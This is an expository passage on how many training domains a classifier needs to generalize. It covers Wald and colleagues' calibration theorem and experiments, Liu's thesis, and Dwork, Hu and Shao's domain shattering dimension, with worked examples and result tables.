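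Wald and colleagues analyze the number of training domains needed for a linear classifier with normally distributed features. The label y is −1 or 1. The stable features have mean yμ and covariance Σ in every domain. The d spurious features have mean yμᵢ and covariance Σᵢ in domain i, and these differ between domains. The classifier converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

The theorem requires k > 2d training domains in general position. Domains are in general position if, for every nonzero vector x with d entries, the k vectors (Σᵢx + μᵢ, 1) span all d + 1 dimensions. A linear classifier calibrated on each of these domains must give every spurious feature a weight of zero, so it is also calibrated on every other domain of this kind. Domains with random means and covariances are almost always in general position.

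The proof compares how much the classifier's score reveals about the label in each domain. In domain i, the score has a mean of y × mᵢ, apart from a constant, and a variance of vᵢ. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the positive class rise with the score at a rate proportional to mᵢ/vᵢ. Calibration on all domains requires the same rate everywhere. Let u be the weights on the spurious features, rescaled so that the common ratio is 1. The condition becomes

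uᵀΣᵢu − μᵢᵀu = c for every domain i,

where c depends only on the stable features. This says that the vector (u, −c) is perpendicular to each of the k vectors (Σᵢu − μᵢ, 1). If u were not zero, these vectors would span all d + 1 dimensions, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. So u must be zero.

For one particular u, d + 1 suitable domains would be enough. The requirement rises to 2d + 1 because the domains have to rule out every possible u, which has d free entries. Wald and colleagues also prove that d + 2 domains are enough if the spurious features are uncorrelated and have equal variance within each domain:

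| Spurious features | Domains, general case | Domains, uncorrelated with equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 21 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 4,097 | 2,050 |

The last row is the number of features in a ResNet-50, if all of them were spurious.

A small case with one spurious feature shows why two domains can be too few. Let both classes be equally common, and let the stable feature have mean y and variance 1. A classifier computes the log-odds as twice the stable feature plus the spurious feature. The spurious feature alone should contribute 2μᵢ/σᵢ² per unit, where yμᵢ is its mean and σᵢ² its variance:

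| Domain | μᵢ | σᵢ² | 2μᵢ/σᵢ² | Accuracy with both features (%) | Accuracy with the stable feature alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 89.0 | 84.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 86.8 | 84.1 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| D | −1 | 2 | −1 | 65.8 | 84.1 |

On A and B, the classifier is perfectly calibrated and more accurate than one that uses only the stable feature, so the problem can't be detected from these two domains. On D, where the spurious feature's correlation with the label is reversed, accuracy falls to 65.8%, and the classifier predicts a probability of 0.95 when the true value is 0.73.

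Adding C to the training data would give three domains but would not help, because the points (σᵢ², μᵢ) for A, B and C lie on one sloping line. With one spurious feature, domains on such a line are not in general position. If D is added instead, the three points no longer lie on one line, and the only classifiers calibrated on A, B and D ignore the spurious feature. Whether three domains are enough therefore depends on how they differ.

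This result doesn't apply to temperature scaling, which divides both weights by the same number and so never removes a feature. No single temperature calibrates the classifier on both A and D. The theorem concerns the number of domains needed while the classifier is learning its weights. Wald and colleagues describe it as a motivation for their methods and not a full justification, because it covers only linear models with unlimited data. Nobody can directly count the spurious features in a deep network.

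A second theorem covers linear regression where some features cause the outcome and shift between domains. In general, more than max(d_c + 2, d) domains, where d_c is the number of causal features, are enough for a calibrated model to give the causal features their true weights and the spurious features zero weight. The theorem requires a stronger form of calibration, in which the model also predicts the variance of the outcome correctly.

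### Tests of the idea

Wald and colleagues tested three ways to improve calibration on several domains at once. Pooled isotonic regression fits one rising function to the outputs on all domains together. Robust isotonic regression chooses the function that minimizes the squared error on the worst domain. The third method, CLOvE, retrains the top layers of the network with a penalty for miscalibration on each domain. They used datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real shifts. The accuracies, in percent, for ordinarily trained networks over four runs were:

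| Data | Accuracy measured on | Original | Pooled | Robust | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, satellite images | Worst region, later years | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | Unseen hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| CivilComments, online comments | Average over groups | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

The gain on FMoW is large compared with the standard deviations, which are under 2 points for both the original network and CLOvE. On Camelyon17, the original network's accuracy varied by 14.4 points between runs, so a gain of 9 points over four runs could be partly luck. On a fourth dataset, used to estimate poverty from satellite images, isotonic regression hardly changed the ordinary network's results.

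These results show that better calibration on known domains can go with higher accuracy on new ones, but Wald and colleagues did not vary the number of domains, so the results give little evidence about how many are needed. Under the general theorem, Camelyon17's four training hospitals would be enough to rule out only one spurious feature. Wald and colleagues also retrained several layers on validation data when applying CLOvE, but did not compare the result with a network retrained the same way without the penalty.

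Colored MNIST is a cleaner test because its spurious feature is known. The images are handwritten digits in two colours, and the task is to tell low digits from high ones. In the main version, the digit disagrees with the label in 25% of cases in every domain. The colour disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in one training domain and 20% in the other, but in 90% in the test domain. A classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy.

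Wald and colleagues used three methods to train 300 models on these two domains. The model with the best validation accuracy was right 85.4% of the time in training and 11.0% in the test domain. When they instead accepted a validation accuracy below 75% and chose the model with the lowest average ECE on the training domains, test accuracy was 65.0%. The threshold matters a lot, and a developer who doesn't know how noisy the labels are has no obvious way to set it.

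In a simplified version with one binary feature for the digit and one for the colour, only the classifier that ignores colour and one with a constant output are perfectly calibrated on two domains. The Gaussian theorem requires three domains for one spurious feature. The number of domains needed therefore depends on the kind of data as well as the number of features.

Liu (2022) varied the number of training domains in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE*. Liu generated ten artificial datasets with four spurious and three stable features, trained seven kinds of classifier on one to ten domains, and tested them on five others. For six of the seven classifiers, the correlation between the number of training domains and accuracy on unseen domains was between 0.85 and 0.92. For AdaBoost, which combines many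 simple classifiers, it was 0.37.

As a control, Liu drew the same total amount of data from a single domain. The correlations between the amount of data and accuracy then ranged from −0.94 for logistic regression to 0.49 for a linear support vector machine. The variety of domains therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. The evidence is modest, because the datasets were small and artificial and Liu added the domains in only one order. With four spurious features, the theorem applies from nine domains on, but the thesis reports correlations rather than the accuracy at each number of domains, so readers can't tell whether anything changed at nine. The correlations also concern accuracy, so the effect on ECE remains untested.

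### How many domains a classifier must see

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a more general result that doesn't assume linear classifiers or normal distributions. In its setting, a developer trains on domains drawn at random from a larger family and wants a classifier whose error stays below a threshold τ on almost all domains in the family. Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that some available classifier has an error at least α below τ on every domain in the family. They call the number of training domains needed the domain sample complexity.

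This number depends on how freely the available classifiers can succeed on some domains and fail on others. Take τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, and four classifiers with these error rates:

| Classifier | Domain 1 | Domain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h₃ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| h₄ | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every combination of success (an error below 0.2) and failure (an error above 0.3) occurs, so the classifiers "shatter" the two domains. Knowing that a classifier succeeds on the first domain doesn't help predict whether it succeeds on the second. The domain shattering dimension G is the size of the largest set of domains that the classifiers can shatter. Shattering three domains requires at least eight classifiers, so a set of four has a dimension of at most two.

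Dwork and colleagues prove that, after training on n random domains, the share of domains where the error exceeds τ is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(G log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

The number of domains needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to G. A lower bound of the same form, but without log² n, shows that no method can do much better in general. However, its proof adds a few domains to the family and uses a slightly stricter threshold.

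The method behind the upper bound picks the classifier with the lowest error on its worst training domain. Ordinary training on the pooled data can miss this classifier. If one classifier has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and another has 0 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest, pooling favours the second because its average error is only 0.25.

The dimension G is small when domains are similar. Suppose a few domains represent the whole family, meaning that each classifier's error on any domain is within α/2 of its error on one of the few. Then G is at most the number of these representatives. For any family, G is at most a constant times V log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way.

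Dwork and colleagues note that their analysis also applies beyond binary classification. The same reasoning can cover temperature scaling if temperatures replace classifiers and NLL replaces the error. For each domain, the temperatures with an acceptable NLL form one interval. Three intervals have six endpoints, so at most seven combinations of success and failure occur as the temperature rises, while shattering three domains requires eight. The dimension is therefore at most two, however many classes there are. With a dimension this low, the complexity of temperature scaling hardly affects the number of domains needed. The requirement that one temperature be acceptable on all domains is harder to meet, and it again leads to the floor in the average error.

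Tsibulsky and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result for classifiers that output sets of labels. They call a classifier successful on a domain if, for every class, the set omits the right label less often than a chosen limit. With at least two input features and no restriction on the domains, linear classifiers can shatter any number of domains, so no number of training domains guarantees that success carries over to unseen domains for every linear classifier.

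The two results probably differ because Dwork and colleagues require a margin between success and failure, while Tsibulsky and colleagues do not. Dwork and colleagues count a classifier as successful only if its error is clearly below the threshold, and their limit on G grows without bound as the margin shrinks to zero.

Restricting the domains makes the number finite. If each class is normally distributed in every domain, and its covariance differs between domains only by a scale factor, the number of training domains needed is proportional to

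C²(d + log(C/δ)) / ε²

Here C is the number of classes, d the number of input features, ε the share of domains where the classifier may fail and δ the probability that the guarantee itself fails. Halving ε quadruples the number of domains required. The formula has an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, a classifier with two classes and ten input features would need about 5,500 domains for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, far more than any of the image collections contain.

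Neither result limits the ECE, since a classifier can be accurate in every domain and still assign the wrong confidence to its predictions. Similarly, a classifier that always outputs every label will always include the right one, but its sets give no information about what its confidence should be.
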